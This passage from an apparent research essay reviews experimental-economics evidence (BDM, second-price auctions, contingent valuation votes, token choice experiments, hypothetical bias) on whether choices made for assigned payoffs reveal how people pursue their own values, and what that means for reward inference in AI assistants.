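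Even participants who fully understand the mirrors may want something other than the money. De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues raise the possibility that people dislike complexity. If so, someone might accept $21 instead of a mirror worth $22.50 because she prefers a plain sum, which would not be a mistake. Oprea's inference depends on the payments outweighing such preferences, which is Smith's dominance condition. But a general dislike of complexity does not explain the whole pattern, because it should lower what people pay for every mirror that pays a gain, and people paid too much for those worth $2.50.

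Oprea also asked participants how likely they thought it was that they had chosen badly. Those with more doubts showed the pattern more strongly, in both gambles and mirrors. Enke and Graeber call this doubt cognitive uncertainty and define it as uncertainty about which decision is best given one's preferences. It is a useful measure because researchers can ask about it even when no payoff scheme defines the right answer. But people may feel it because the problem is hard or because they are unsure what they want. Analysts can therefore treat it as a reason to rely less on a choice, but they cannot use it to work out what the person should have chosen.

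### Delayed payments without the delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) applied the same idea to choices about time. People often seem very impatient about short delays and much less so about longer ones, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. For example, someone might value $100 received in a month at $90 today, and $100 received in a year at $70. The value she places on the money falls by 10% over the first month, but only by about 2% a month after that.

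To check whether this is impatience, a researcher can replace the delay with a calculation. For example, the researcher could offer $100 today, reduced by 4% for each of a stated number of steps. One step leaves $96, and twelve leave $61. If the participant still values these offers at $90 and $70, she has undervalued the first and overvalued the second, and impatience can't be the reason because both would pay today. People who don't work out the compounding may give answers that change too little with the number of steps.

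According to Oprea's summary, the three researchers used such "atemporal mirrors," measured cognitive uncertainty, and varied how complex the choices were. They concluded that hyperbolic discounting results mainly from complexity, which makes people respond too weakly to the length of a delay. An IRL method that treated those choices as accurate would record the weak response as part of what the person wants. An assistant using the result could then turn down a worthwhile investment to get her a payment a month sooner.

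Correcting for the error is harder than detecting it. In a mirror, the experimenter sets the rate at which money loses value, so the right price is known. With real delays, each person has her own rate, which the experimenter doesn't know. The mirrors can show that she reacts too little to the difference between one step and twelve, but not how much a year's wait matters to her.

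## Buying with assigned values and with one's own

Unlike a mirror, an ordinary good such as a mug has no known correct price for a particular person. Economists sell ordinary goods in the laboratory to find out what people would pay for them, and some have used the same procedures to sell cards with assigned values. Comparing the two kinds of sale is the closest existing research comes to testing whether methods that work for paid goals also work for people's own values.

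### Two procedures that reward honesty

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Economists also call it a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure (BDM), from 1964, replaces the rival bids with a price the experimenter draws at random. The buyer first states the most she would pay. If the drawn price is no higher, she buys at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing.

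In both procedures, the buyer's bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays. The price is the highest rival bid in the auction and the drawn number in BDM. Suppose the experimenter will give her $6 for a card. The table shows her profit from three possible bids.

| Price | She bids $4 | She bids $6 | She bids $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $5 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $7 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |
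| $9 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bidding $6 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. Her best bid therefore doesn't depend on what she expects her rivals to do or on her attitude to risk, whereas in a first-price auction it would depend on both.

A mistaken bid can still cost little. If every BDM price from $0 to $10 is equally likely, bidding $8 for an item worth $6 to the buyer costs her only 20 cents on average. In the auction, the cost depends on the rivals' bids. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2002) compared the two procedures with French consumers in *Revealing Consumers' Willingness-To-Pay*, a working paper for a study published in 2004. They measured the average gap between bids and true values, and how widely the bids were scattered. The auction revealed values better, at least with the training these consumers received. The researchers suspect this is because of how payoffs change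 with the bid in each procedure.

In *Do people always pay less than they say?* (Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues, 2011), students in Paris and Lyon bid in the auction in groups of nine, with assigned values from 24 to 84 units of experimental money. Over nine rounds, each student held each of the nine values once. In the four groups that bid for real money, the bids added up to between 102 and 107% of the assigned values. Individual bids were much less accurate, and their random part had a standard deviation of about 14 units.

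Students with the lowest value overbid most, by 6 to 65% depending on the group. This mistake cost them almost nothing. If the others bid their true values, a student with a value of 24 could bid anything up to 84 without winning. Her bid therefore overstates her value, as the bids of low-value players did in Nisan and Noti's experiment.

### A card worth two dollars

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested BDM on about the simplest good possible, a card that people could exchange for $2 in cash. Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a randomly drawn price was at least that high, they sold the card and received the drawn price, so the best answer was $2. Only about 17% gave that answer.

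Cason and Plott attribute the errors to participants misunderstanding the rules. They argue that some mistook the procedure for a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price she named. Suppose a seller believes this, the item is worth $2 to her, and the drawn price can be anything from $0 to $6. She thinks that asking for *a* dollars will gain her *a* − 2 dollars with probability (6 − *a*)/6, so $4 seems the best price to ask. If the experimenter raises the top price to $8, the best price seems to be $5.

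A buyer with the same misconception thinks she will pay her own bid. With prices of up to $6, she expects a bid of b to gain her 2 − b with probability b/6, so she bids $1.

Taken at face value, these answers imply that the card is worth $4 to owners and $1 to non-owners, and that its value to owners rises with the range of possible prices. Researchers have reported similar patterns for ordinary goods. They call the first the endowment effect and often explain it by people's reluctance to give up what they own. They treat the second as evidence that preferences depend on how a choice is presented. Neither explanation is plausible for a card worth exactly $2 in cash, so the patterns can come from a misreading of the rules. Finding them in BDM data on mugs or chocolate therefore does not establish that people have unusual preferences.

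People may still have such preferences. The experiment doesn't rule them out, because someone can become attached to a mug in a way she can't to a $2 card. An observer who knew about the misreading could also correct for it, much as Reddy and colleagues corrected for a player's wrong beliefs about thrusters. An asking price of $4 with a top price of $6 implies a value of 2 · 4 − 6, or $2. But if someone understood the rules and correctly asked for $2, the same correction would give a value of −$2, so the observer has to know who misread the rules.

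The failure does not seem to be a fluke, since only about 8% of participants stated the right value in a later study. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* tests the proposed explanation in two further ways, both comparing how people behave in BDM with how they behave in the task they supposedly mistake it for. If people had simply confused the two, they should behave alike in both.

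### Votes and surveys

Governments often want to know what people would pay for things that no shop sells, such as cleaner rivers. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents say whether they would accept a certain cost in return for such a good, or how much they would pay at most. Usually nobody has to pay, so the answers may show hypothetical bias, a difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) traces experimental comparisons of stated and actual payments back to work by Peter Bohm in 1972.

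*Induced-value tests of the referendum voting mechanism* (Taylor, McKee and colleagues, 2001) looked for this bias in votes on a good with assigned values. Participants voted against their own interest 16.1% of the time when real money depended on the result and 16.8% when it didn't. Most of these errors occurred when a person's value and cost differed by $1 or less, and mistaken yes votes were roughly as common as mistaken no votes.

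In *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, Vossler and McKee (2006) extended the test to other types of question. They had 264 students at the University of Tennessee vote on whether everyone in their group should receive a "good", which was money. A card told each student what the good was worth to her, from $1.50 to $9.50. A student with a value of $4.50 should vote yes at a cost of $3 and no at a cost of $5. The vote affected earnings for 138 of the students. Some students saw a $2 range of possible values instead of an exact one.

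The table shows the percentage of students who departed from the best answer.

| Question | Any error | Errors of more than $1 |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no vote | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| One vote, then "how certain are you?" | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Circle the highest acceptable cost | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Yes or no to each of ten costs | 44.7% | 18.7% |
| "Definitely yes" to "definitely no" for each of ten costs (two versions) | 75.9%, 80.5% | 46.1%, 49.6% |

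Vossler and McKee conclude that the single vote works best. The comparison puts the questions with ten costs at a disadvantage, though, because one wrong answer in ten counts as an error. A student with an 8.7% chance of error on each of ten independent votes would make at least one error about 60% of the time, which is more than the 44.7% in the table. Circling the highest acceptable cost has a more serious problem, which is that students with exact values tended to understate them.

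Real and hypothetical votes did not differ significantly on any question, but the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. For example, 50% of 40 students with real payments and exact values made errors when they circled a cost, compared with 33% of 30 students with hypothetical payments (p = 0.22). Critics of surveys would expect more errors with hypothetical payments, not fewer.

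Errors became less common as the gap between value and cost grew, by about 3 to 7 percentage points per dollar depending on the question. The Boltzmann model predicts such a decline. But students were about as accurate when they had no money at stake, so a larger gap probably reduced errors by making the comparison easier, not by making errors more expensive. A β fitted to these votes would then measure how hard the numbers were to compare.

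Assigned values do not always eliminate the bias. Mozumder and Berrens (2007), in *Investigating hypothetical bias*, made the benefit of the good depend on how many people voted for it, so voters couldn't be sure what they would get. They found a significant gap between hypothetical and real votes. Vossler and McKee found no such gap with uncertain values, but their students only had to consider a range printed on a card, not what other people would do.

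### Adding up the value of a token

In a choice experiment, people choose between goods that differ in several features, and the analyst infers how much each feature is worth to them. The British Treasury recommends the method for valuing public projects. *Are choice experiments reliable?* (Luchini and Watson, 2014) tested the method with tokens whose features had assigned values, and found that people often failed to choose the most profitable token. *Discrete Choice under Oaths* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) gives details of this experiment and adds new groups.

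Each token had a size, a colour and a shape, and its value was the sum of the amounts assigned to these three features. A small yellow square was worth £0.50 + £1.50 + £6, or £8. A large blue circle was worth £4 + £2 + £1.50, or £7.50. If the square costs £4 and the circle £3, the circle is the better purchase, with a profit of £4.50 compared with £4 for the square. Students at the University of Aberdeen made nine choices of this kind, and could also buy nothing.

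| Condition | Most profitable choices |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 56.3% |
| Hypothetical, with a calculator | 61.6% |
| Real payment | 59.9% |
| Real payment, with a calculator | 64.9% |
| Hypothetical, after an oath to tell the truth | 78.3% |

Payment made students take longer over their choices, but did not significantly improve them. Half of the students with a calculator never opened it.

These errors seem systematic. In the hypothetical group without a calculator, 45% of students got exactly six of the nine choices right, and nobody got more than seven. If every student had the same chance of being right on every choice, at most 27% should have got exactly six. Many students may have followed the same faulty rule, such as paying too much attention to one feature, and so made mistakes on the same choices. An analyst would then mistake the rule for a preference, and adding more students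 would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The oath was voluntary, and all but one student signed it. Jacquemet and colleagues think it worked by committing people to honesty. They also tried an oath to do the task conscientiously and another to do one's duty. Both slowed students about as much as the truth-telling oath did but improved their choices much less, so greater effort alone doesn't explain the result. Honesty doesn't obviously explain it either, because students in the hypothetical groups had nothing to gain by lying about which token was best. The oath changed how people answered rather than how the analyst interpreted the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did the same in 2025 when they trained people to judge routes.

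The error rate was 8.7% in a single vote and over 40% with tokens, probably in large part because the voters could read the good's value from a card, while the token buyers had to calculate it from its parts. People deciding what a cleaner river is worth to them have no such card, so in that respect they are more like the token buyers.

### The same procedures with real goods

In *Homegrown values and hypothetical surveys*, Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995) asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they would buy juicers, chocolate or calculators. When people didn't have to pay, 31% said yes, compared with 9% when they did. A later review by Harrison and Rutström found that people overstated what they would pay in 34 of 39 comparisons, by a median of about 67%.

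The question format that did best with assigned values therefore did badly here. But the goods, participants and instructions also differed between the studies. Murphy, Stevens and Yadav (2010), in *A Comparison of Induced Value and Home-Grown Value Experiments*, removed most of these differences by asking the same people about both kinds of good with the same procedures. Hypothetical payment made no detectable difference with assigned values, but with real goods, people's hypothetical values were roughly double what they paid. Both results held for a private good, a public good and a private good that the group provided by voting.

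The gap was even larger in the French auctions. With assigned values, Jacquemet and colleagues found that hypothetical bids totaled 98 to 112% of the true values and did not differ significantly from real bids. They then used the same auction to sell the symbolic adoption of a dolphin, a donation to the conservation charity WWF. Bidders earned about €19 beforehand, partly by answering quiz questions. Each group in the table had 18 students, who bid five times.

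| | Hypothetical | Real | Real, with permission to sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | €17.43 | €2.98 | €1.45 (if they bid) |
| Bids of zero | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Bids above the student's earnings | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals to bid | not offered | not offered | 41% |

The hypothetical bids were clearly too high for many students to have meant them as real offers. The researchers argue that the real bids were too low, because students who felt trapped in the auction bid zero to get out of it. The last column supports part of this argument, since zero bids almost disappeared once students could sit out. But students with no interest in adopting a dolphin would also sit out. And if feeling trapped had lowered the other bids too, students who chose to take part should have bid more than the roughly €4 average of the non-zero bids in the ordinary real auction. They bid €1.45 on average.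 With so few students, this difference could be due to who happened to be in each group.

Replacing the card with a dolphin changed more than the source of the value. Students could earn money from the card but could only spend it on the dolphin. Bidding high on a dolphin also looks generous, and in the hypothetical auction students could look generous without paying. Murphy and colleagues used a private good, which makes generosity less likely as a general explanation. Both teams suspect that the gap arises when people have to form a value for themselves, which they don't have to do with a card.

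Hypothetical bias also varies between places. Jacquemet and colleagues describe a study by Ehmke, Lusk and List in which people voted on buying bottled water. Americans overstated what they would pay, participants in China and Niger tended to understate it, and the French overstated it the least.

A procedure that does well with assigned values can therefore do badly with real goods when nobody has to pay. It is much harder to tell whether it also does badly when people do pay. The paid auction recovered the assigned values to within a few per cent on average, but nobody knows what a dolphin was worth to the students, so €2.98 can't be checked against a true value. The ranking of procedures may carry over to real goods better than their accuracy does. Vossler and McKee found the fewest errors with yes-or-no questions, and they cite meta-analyses in which such questions also had some of the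 smallest gaps between hypothetical and real payment.

### Checking a value that nobody assigned

When people have no assigned value, researchers usually compare hypothetical answers with real payments. A large gap shows that at least one of the two is wrong but not which, and the dolphin auction gives some reason to doubt the real payments as well. The absence of a gap is also weak evidence that both are right. The token experiment would have passed this check even though only 56.3% of hypothetical choices and 59.9% of paid ones were correct. Someone who misreads the BDM rules can also give the same wrong answer whether or not she has to pay.

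Hypothetical questions also differ in how much depends on the answers, so comparisons should not treat all unpaid surveys alike. *Truth in Consequentiality* reports a field experiment with conditions that ranged from binding payment to no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without paying if they see more than a weak chance that their answers will influence policy.

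Researchers can also check whether people's answers are consistent. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen gave people the same choices about a market good twice, two weeks apart, with real payments. They found very good agreement between the two rounds, both in the choices and in the inferred preferences. This makes it unlikely that people were choosing at random. But a consistency check can't detect a mistake that people make every time, such as ignoring the cost when buying tokens or asking $4 for a $2 card.

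A more demanding test of consistency is to change something that shouldn't affect the seller's answer, such as the top of the BDM price range. If she raises her price to $5 when the top of the range rises to $8, the experimenter can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the card is worth. With an ordinary good such as a mug, the cause is uncertain, because a seller who understands the rules but is unsure what the mug is worth might change her answer after taking the range as a hint about the market price.

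An experimenter can check bids against prices outside the experiment. Suppose a shop sells a jacket for $40 and anyone can easily resell it for $25. A buyer who knows this should bid at least $25, even if she dislikes the jacket, and no more than $40, even if she loves it. A bid of $15 or $60 suggests a mistake, unless she finds reselling or going to the shop a nuisance. The experimenter learns little from a bid of $30, because it could come from a buyer who would get $30 of use from the jacket and bid correctly, or from one who misread the rules. If the shop and resale prices are the same, the check is exact, but how much she likes the jacket no longer affects what she should bid.

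## Whether results carry over to people's own values

Every exact check in these experiments depends on replacing whatever the participant would have wanted with a stated payment. For example, if every buyer can resell a jacket for the same known price, an experimenter can check a bid for it to the cent, but only because the buyer's taste in jackets no longer matters. To learn what participants themselves want, the experimenter has to assume that they pursue their own goals the way they pursue paid ones.

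### The transfer assumption

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p turns a reward function R into behaviour. Let p_paid be the planner a person uses when somebody has assigned the reward, and p_own the one she uses when the reward is her own. The transfer assumption is that

p_paid(R) = p_own(R) for every reward function R.

The equation is useful only if she has a reward function of her own. If no stable reward function underlies her unpaid choices, there is nothing to infer, even if the two planners are identical.

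In the Boltzmann model, paid choices reveal β_paid, but unpaid choices reveal only the product β_own · D, where D is the difference in value between two options. A researcher who divides that product by β_paid gets

inferred difference = (β_own / β_paid) · D.

This is correct if the ratio is 1. Any other ratio would do no harm if he knew it, but he can't measure it the way he measured β_paid, because he has no record of D.

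### The case for carrying results over

Smith calls his version of the assumption the precept of parallelism. It states that propositions about people and markets that researchers have tested in the laboratory also hold outside it under similar conditions. Smith borrowed the idea from the astronomer Harlow Shapley, who thought that the same physical laws seem to hold everywhere. Astronomy could hardly have begun if astronomers had refused to apply laboratory findings about gases to the stars.

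Smith has two answers for critics who call experiments unrealistic. If the theory being tested also leaves out the feature they say is missing, their criticism applies to the theory as much as to the experiment. And a critic without field data showing that the feature matters is only speculating. Smith also denies that assigned values are unique to laboratories. A share in Chrysler is worth something because its owner can claim part of the company's earnings, much as a card in an experiment is worth $3.50 because the experimenter will redeem it. This reply works well for experiments about traders, but it helps less with reward inference, because people want the money from their shares for something else, and the observer is trying to find out what that is.

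Smith concedes that behaviour may depend on the environment, and that only comparisons between environments can show whether it does. In 2007, the economists Levitt and List argued that experimenters extrapolated too freely from laboratory results. Laboratories differ from markets in how closely people are watched, how anonymous they are, the context, the stakes and who takes part.

According to Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Colin Camerer replies that experimenters can change most of these features when they need to. He also reads parallelism more loosely than its critics do. On his reading, students in a currency-trading experiment need not behave like professional traders, as long as being a professional makes about as much difference in the laboratory as outside it. By the same reasoning, β could differ between assigned values and people's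 own values, if researchers could learn how it differed.

Camerer also counted how often laboratory and field results differed. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a term paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, he found one clear difference among six closely matched pairs of studies and two among more than 20 looser ones. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* objects that he treated statistically insignificant differences as agreement, and reports that a simple regression on the raw data from two of List's studies showed significant differences. The objection is fair, although a student's regressions don't settle much.

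One of the better-known results in Camerer's favour came later, when Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas pooled 34 studies of how much people's output rises when a co-worker produces more. They concluded that laboratory studies give results comparable to field studies, as Yirka (2015) reported in *Study shows economic studies done in lab offer similar results*.

But this debate is mostly about a different comparison from the one that matters here.

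| | Assigned value | Own value |
|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory | A card worth $6 | A mug to take home |
| Outside | Picking fruit for a fixed sum per kilo | Buying the week's groceries |

Levitt, List and Camerer debate whether laboratory results carry over to the field. The transfer assumption is that results carry over from rewards set by someone else to people's own values. Fruit pickers on piece rates may respond to each other just as laboratory participants do, but they too are working for a reward that somebody else set.

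Kessler and Vesterlund think that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that the direction of a laboratory effect usually holds elsewhere and dispute only its size. The direction carries over to someone's own values if β_own is positive, meaning that she tends to pick what she likes better. An assistant that has to weigh her liking for a mug against its price also needs the size. Kessler and Vesterlund doubt that the size of laboratory estimates of generosity carries over, and compare expecting this to predicting someone's demand for every good from her demand for one. Camerer is more optimistic about loss aversion and impatience, because laboratory and field estimates differ about as much as estimates from two laboratories do. But that could also be true if all the estimates varied widely.

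In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) defends laboratory experiments against economists who would abandon them. He argues that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities, and that researchers have wrongly treated them as rival measurements of the same quantity. On that view, β_paid is a good estimate of a different quantity rather than a poor estimate of β_own.

### Values that nobody has written down

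There are two well-known accounts of how people work out what something is worth to them when no card states it.

Charles Plott, an early experimental economist, set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them in unfamiliar situations, and that with enough practice and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect those preferences. If this is right, β_own starts low and rises with experience, and a rule fitted to practised participants should describe practised shoppers.

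Plott's hypothesis is that people have hidden preferences that obey expected utility theory, and that practice reveals them. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes tests of this hypothesis that Sugden and his colleagues ran around 2000. Participants' choices often still violated the theory after repeated experience with real payments, sometimes in markets. A defender of Plott could answer that some people may have stable preferences that violate the theory. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that hidden preferences obey expected utility theory than against the claim that practice reveals them.

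Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's treating rational choice as needing no explanation and using psychology only to explain lapses. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. A researcher who studies only the errors, or only the successes, would miss the mechanism behind both. For reward inference, this suggests studying the cues people use to judge what they want, which participants don't need when a card tells them the value as a number.

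In his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it. His main evidence is preference reversal, in which many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but name a higher price for the second bet. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with real payments and better controls, but it persisted.

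An observer who watches such a person choose will infer one ranking of the options, and an observer who asks her for prices will infer the reverse. Neither has made an error that a better β would fix. But people who construct a preference don't necessarily do so at random, and they sometimes have a view about which of their answers to keep. Kahneman told Sugden about an informal study in which people said whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already paid for, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first and said no often changed their minds after answering the cash question. Those who answered the cash question first stuck with their decision to buy.

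Kahneman concluded that people recognise the answer about cash as closer to what they really want. In another problem, people preferred different medical programmes depending on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. When shown the conflict, they were dumbfounded and endorsed neither answer. Sugden doubts that there is a "true self" to consult. If Kahneman is right, a person may have a reward function to infer in some choices but not in others, and experiments with payoffs could not have revealed the choices where it is missing, because paying people always makes some answer the right one.

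### One scale by design

A payoff scheme puts every option on a single scale of money. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that some of people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, and that a list of preferences loses much of what people mean by words such as "kind" or "dignified".

The standard philosophical test of whether two options are equally valuable is to improve one slightly. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job near her parents and one abroad. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, an extra $100 a year for the job abroad would settle it. If she still can't decide, the jobs weren't equal, and neither was better. A participant choosing between two $10 cards never faces this problem, because one extra cent is enough to decide.

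The test is not conclusive, because a person who is very unsure what each job is worth to her would also barely react to $100, and a model with a low β would describe her choices well. The two explanations can be told apart only if she stays undecided after learning everything she could want to know about the jobs.

Experiments that pay people money can't test whether people's own values fit on one scale, because the experimenter knows the right answer only if all the payoffs are on one scale. If an experimenter paid in chocolate and phone credit without stating an exchange rate, participants would decide for themselves how to trade one for the other, and the experimenter would no longer know the right answer.

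Vernon Smith acknowledges in his precepts for economics experiments that people's values have many dimensions. Payments have to outweigh all the others, so a well-run experiment suppresses the kind of value that reward inference is meant to find. Plott points out in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that experimenters rely on the theory of rational choice to induce preferences before they test anything. He adds that direct tests can reject the theory, and that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

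### Payment can change what people are trying to do

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) shows how extrapolating from paid to unpaid behaviour can go wrong. Israeli students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. All received a fixed fee, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

| Extra payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
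|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

Students who earned nothing extra got more than 28 answers right. A researcher who had seen only the three groups with an extra payment would have predicted fewer than 23, because among those groups people did worst at the lowest rate. The students with no extra payment were pursuing something, perhaps pride or a sense of having agreed to help, and a tiny payment seems to have displaced that motive without providing much motivation of its own.

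In a second experiment, schoolchildren collected donations for charity. Unpaid children raised the most, an average of 239 shekels. Those paid a 1% commission raised an average of 154, and those paid 10% raised 219.

Defenders of paid experiments can point out that most pay much more than a tenth of a shekel per answer, and that the most common result in Camerer and Hogarth's review was that pay made no difference to average performance. This is a good defense of experiments about markets, but it doesn't support the assumption that results carry over to people's own values. A large payment restores control by overpowering the other motive, which is the one that will be at work when the payment stops. Average performance can also stay the same while people's reasons change. Two students who each get 30 answers right, one for money and one for pride, may react very differently to a harder test.

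### Stakes, delay, temptation and feedback

Apart from who sets the goal, people's own decisions also differ from paid ones in their stakes, frequency and feedback. Somebody choosing a pension makes the decision once or twice, for large sums, and learns how it turned out decades later. A participant in an experiment makes dozens of decisions for small sums and often sees each result within seconds. It isn't clear which person should look more rational, since high stakes encourage care but rare feedback leaves mistakes uncorrected.

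The best reply to the worry is that experimenters can bring many of these conditions into the laboratory. Kessler and Vesterlund give the example of Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. In early laboratory studies, these auctions raised less money than sealed bids, but a field study found the reverse. The price had fallen by about 1 or 2% of the top price every second in the laboratory, and by about 5% a day in the field. Katok and Kwasnica later reproduced both results in a laboratory by making the price fall quickly in some auctions and slowly in others, so the apparent gap between laboratory and field had come from the speed of the auction.

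Temptation is harder to reproduce, because people don't crave tokens. Suppose a woman eats cake at lunch three days in five and regrets it each time. An observer who has estimated how often she slips from experiments with tokens, where she hardly ever does, will conclude that she wants the cake. The experimenter could bring real cake into the laboratory and pay her a dollar to leave it alone. But if she eats it anyway, she may have given in to temptation or judged that the cake was worth more than a dollar, and the experimenter can't tell which from her choice.

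### The rule shifts even between paid tasks

The way people pursue a reward changes even between tasks that both pay money, so researchers cannot concentrate only on the step from paid rewards to people's own values.

Shih-Wei Wu, Mauricio Delgado and Laurence Maloney compared two such tasks in *Economic Decision-Making Compared with an Equivalent Motor Task* (2009). Participants first practised touching targets on a screen within a time limit, which showed the researchers how often each person hit a target of a given size. A small target with a large prize was equivalent to a lottery with a small chance of winning that prize. The same people then chose between targets in one task and between lotteries with the same odds in the other. When choosing between lotteries, they acted as if small chances were larger than they were and large chances smaller, as prospect theory predicts, but they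 did the opposite when choosing between targets.

The effect on inference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone treats a 5% chance as 12% in a lottery, but as 2% when she has to hit a target. She is indifferent between a certain $1 and a 5% chance of hitting a target for a prize only she knows. An observer who calibrated her on lotteries will infer a prize of about $8, when it is $50. Both tasks paid in money, so the source of the value can't explain the difference. A likelier cause is that people are told the odds of a lottery but have to learn their own odds of hitting a target from experience, which is also how they learn most odds in ordinary life.

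Andreas Pedroni and colleagues looked for stability on a larger scale in *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), measuring the risk attitudes of 1,507 people with six methods. The results differed between methods in absolute terms, in how they ranked people from cautious to bold, and in the parameters of prospect theory that best fitted each person. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when a task calls for them, as Slovic would have expected.

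Noisy measurement could explain some of the disagreement. If people's scores correlate at only 0.5 when they repeat the same task, then two tasks this noisy will also correlate at about 0.5, even if they measure exactly the same trait. Low correlations between tasks therefore make a person's attitude seem to change more than it does. But noise alone would not turn overweighting of small chances into underweighting, which is what happened with the targets.

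Results can also depend on small choices in an experiment's design. List describes a project by Huber and colleagues (2023) that randomly assigned thousands of participants to experiments designed by many research teams, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effect seemed to vary between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. A researcher who fits β in a single game and reports only the sampling error is therefore likely to be too confident about how well the result applies to other games, and even more so about choices outside games.

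### Is a failure more informative than a success?

Paid experiments might serve as a filter for rationality models. A model that can't describe people who know exactly what they are pursuing probably won't describe people who don't, while passing would show only that a model works in the easiest case. The economist Arthur Schram, whom Kessler and Vesterlund quote, compares the laboratory to a wind tunnel, where a crash means an aeroplane needs a new design but a successful test isn't enough to clear it for passengers.

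To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 50% chance of holding for people's own values. Suppose also that it passes a paid test 90% of the time if it does hold, and 60% of the time if it doesn't, because paid tasks are simple. Passing then raises the chance that the model holds from 50% to 60%, and failing lowers it to 20%.

The result depends mostly on the 90% figure, which is far too high in some cases. For example, a woman who has driven in the same city for 20 years may brake, merge and pick routes so well that a model that treats her as nearly optimal would recover her priorities accurately. In the laboratory, she steers a dot around a grid with four keys and earns points for avoiding purple squares. She oversteers and plans only two moves ahead, so the near-optimal model fails the test. A researcher who then replaces it with a model that fits her dot-steering will lose a good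 account of her driving. If such cases bring the 90% down to 65%, a pass leaves the chance at 52% and a failure leaves it at 47%, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the experiment.

*What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* provides the closest evidence. It tested students, bridge professionals, world-class poker players and American professional footballers in games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable. An earlier study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij had found that footballers played almost exactly as theory recommends. The new experiments found little evidence that experience outside the laboratory improved play in it, even for poker players who randomise for high stakes. They did not measure how well the same people randomise in their own work, so they show that skill at randomising may not carry over to the laboratory, but do not prove that these players had that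 skill.

Schram's claim was about general theories, and it still seems right for them. A clear laboratory failure is a counterexample to a theory of how people everywhere respond to incentives. But a model of how practised people behave in a familiar setting doesn't cover unfamiliar ones, so before counting a failure against it, a researcher should check whether participants were still improving when the session ended.

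Even a successful experiment may not show what to carry over to people's own values. In Smith's 2002 paper, a bidder in a first-price auction might maximise either her chance of winning times the square root of her profit, or the square of that chance times her profit. The second quantity is the square of the first, so the same bid maximises both, and no number of auctions for money can show which one she is maximising. In either case, against two rivals like herself, she bids 80% of what the item is worth to her.

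Now suppose she and two colleagues bid hours of overtime for a day off. If she is cautious specifically about money and weighs every hour equally, she will bid two thirds of what the day is worth to her. If she is pessimistic about her chances, she will still bid 80%. A bid of 8 hours therefore means that the day is worth 12 hours to her in the first case and 10 in the second. Both models passed the paid test completely, but they give different values when the prize is something other than money.

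An experiment can confirm the direction of an effect that theory predicts and still mislead about what happens outside the laboratory. Theory and laboratory experiments agreed that charities raise more from all-pay auctions, where losers pay too, than from other methods. In field studies, donations fell. The experiments were based on the assumption that everybody would take part, but Kessler and Vesterlund report that real donors stayed away.

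### Experiments that would narrow the gap

The most direct design has the same person choose both for pay and by her own preferences. In the earlier mug example, a participant picked the blue mug over the red one 73% of the time. That fits either a difference of 2 pence with the β of 0.5 from her paid choices, or a difference of 4 pence with a β of 0.25. To tell these apart, the experimenter can offer 4 pence with the red mug and ask again. She should now pick the blue mug 27% of the time if β carried over, and half the time if it fell to 0.25.

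This works because the added money changes an option's value by a known amount. Its effect on her choices reveals β_own even if no one knows what the mugs are worth to her, as long as an extra penny counts the same to her with a mug as with a token. The method can't detect a constant error. If a flattering photograph makes her overrate the blue mug by a penny every time, the estimate of her preference will include that penny.

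Choice experiments already vary prices, so this test would use a familiar kind of data. Murphy and colleagues came close to it in 2010, when they asked the same people about both goods with assigned values and real goods. But they compared hypothetical answers with actual payments, rather than comparing how strongly each person's choices responded to a penny.

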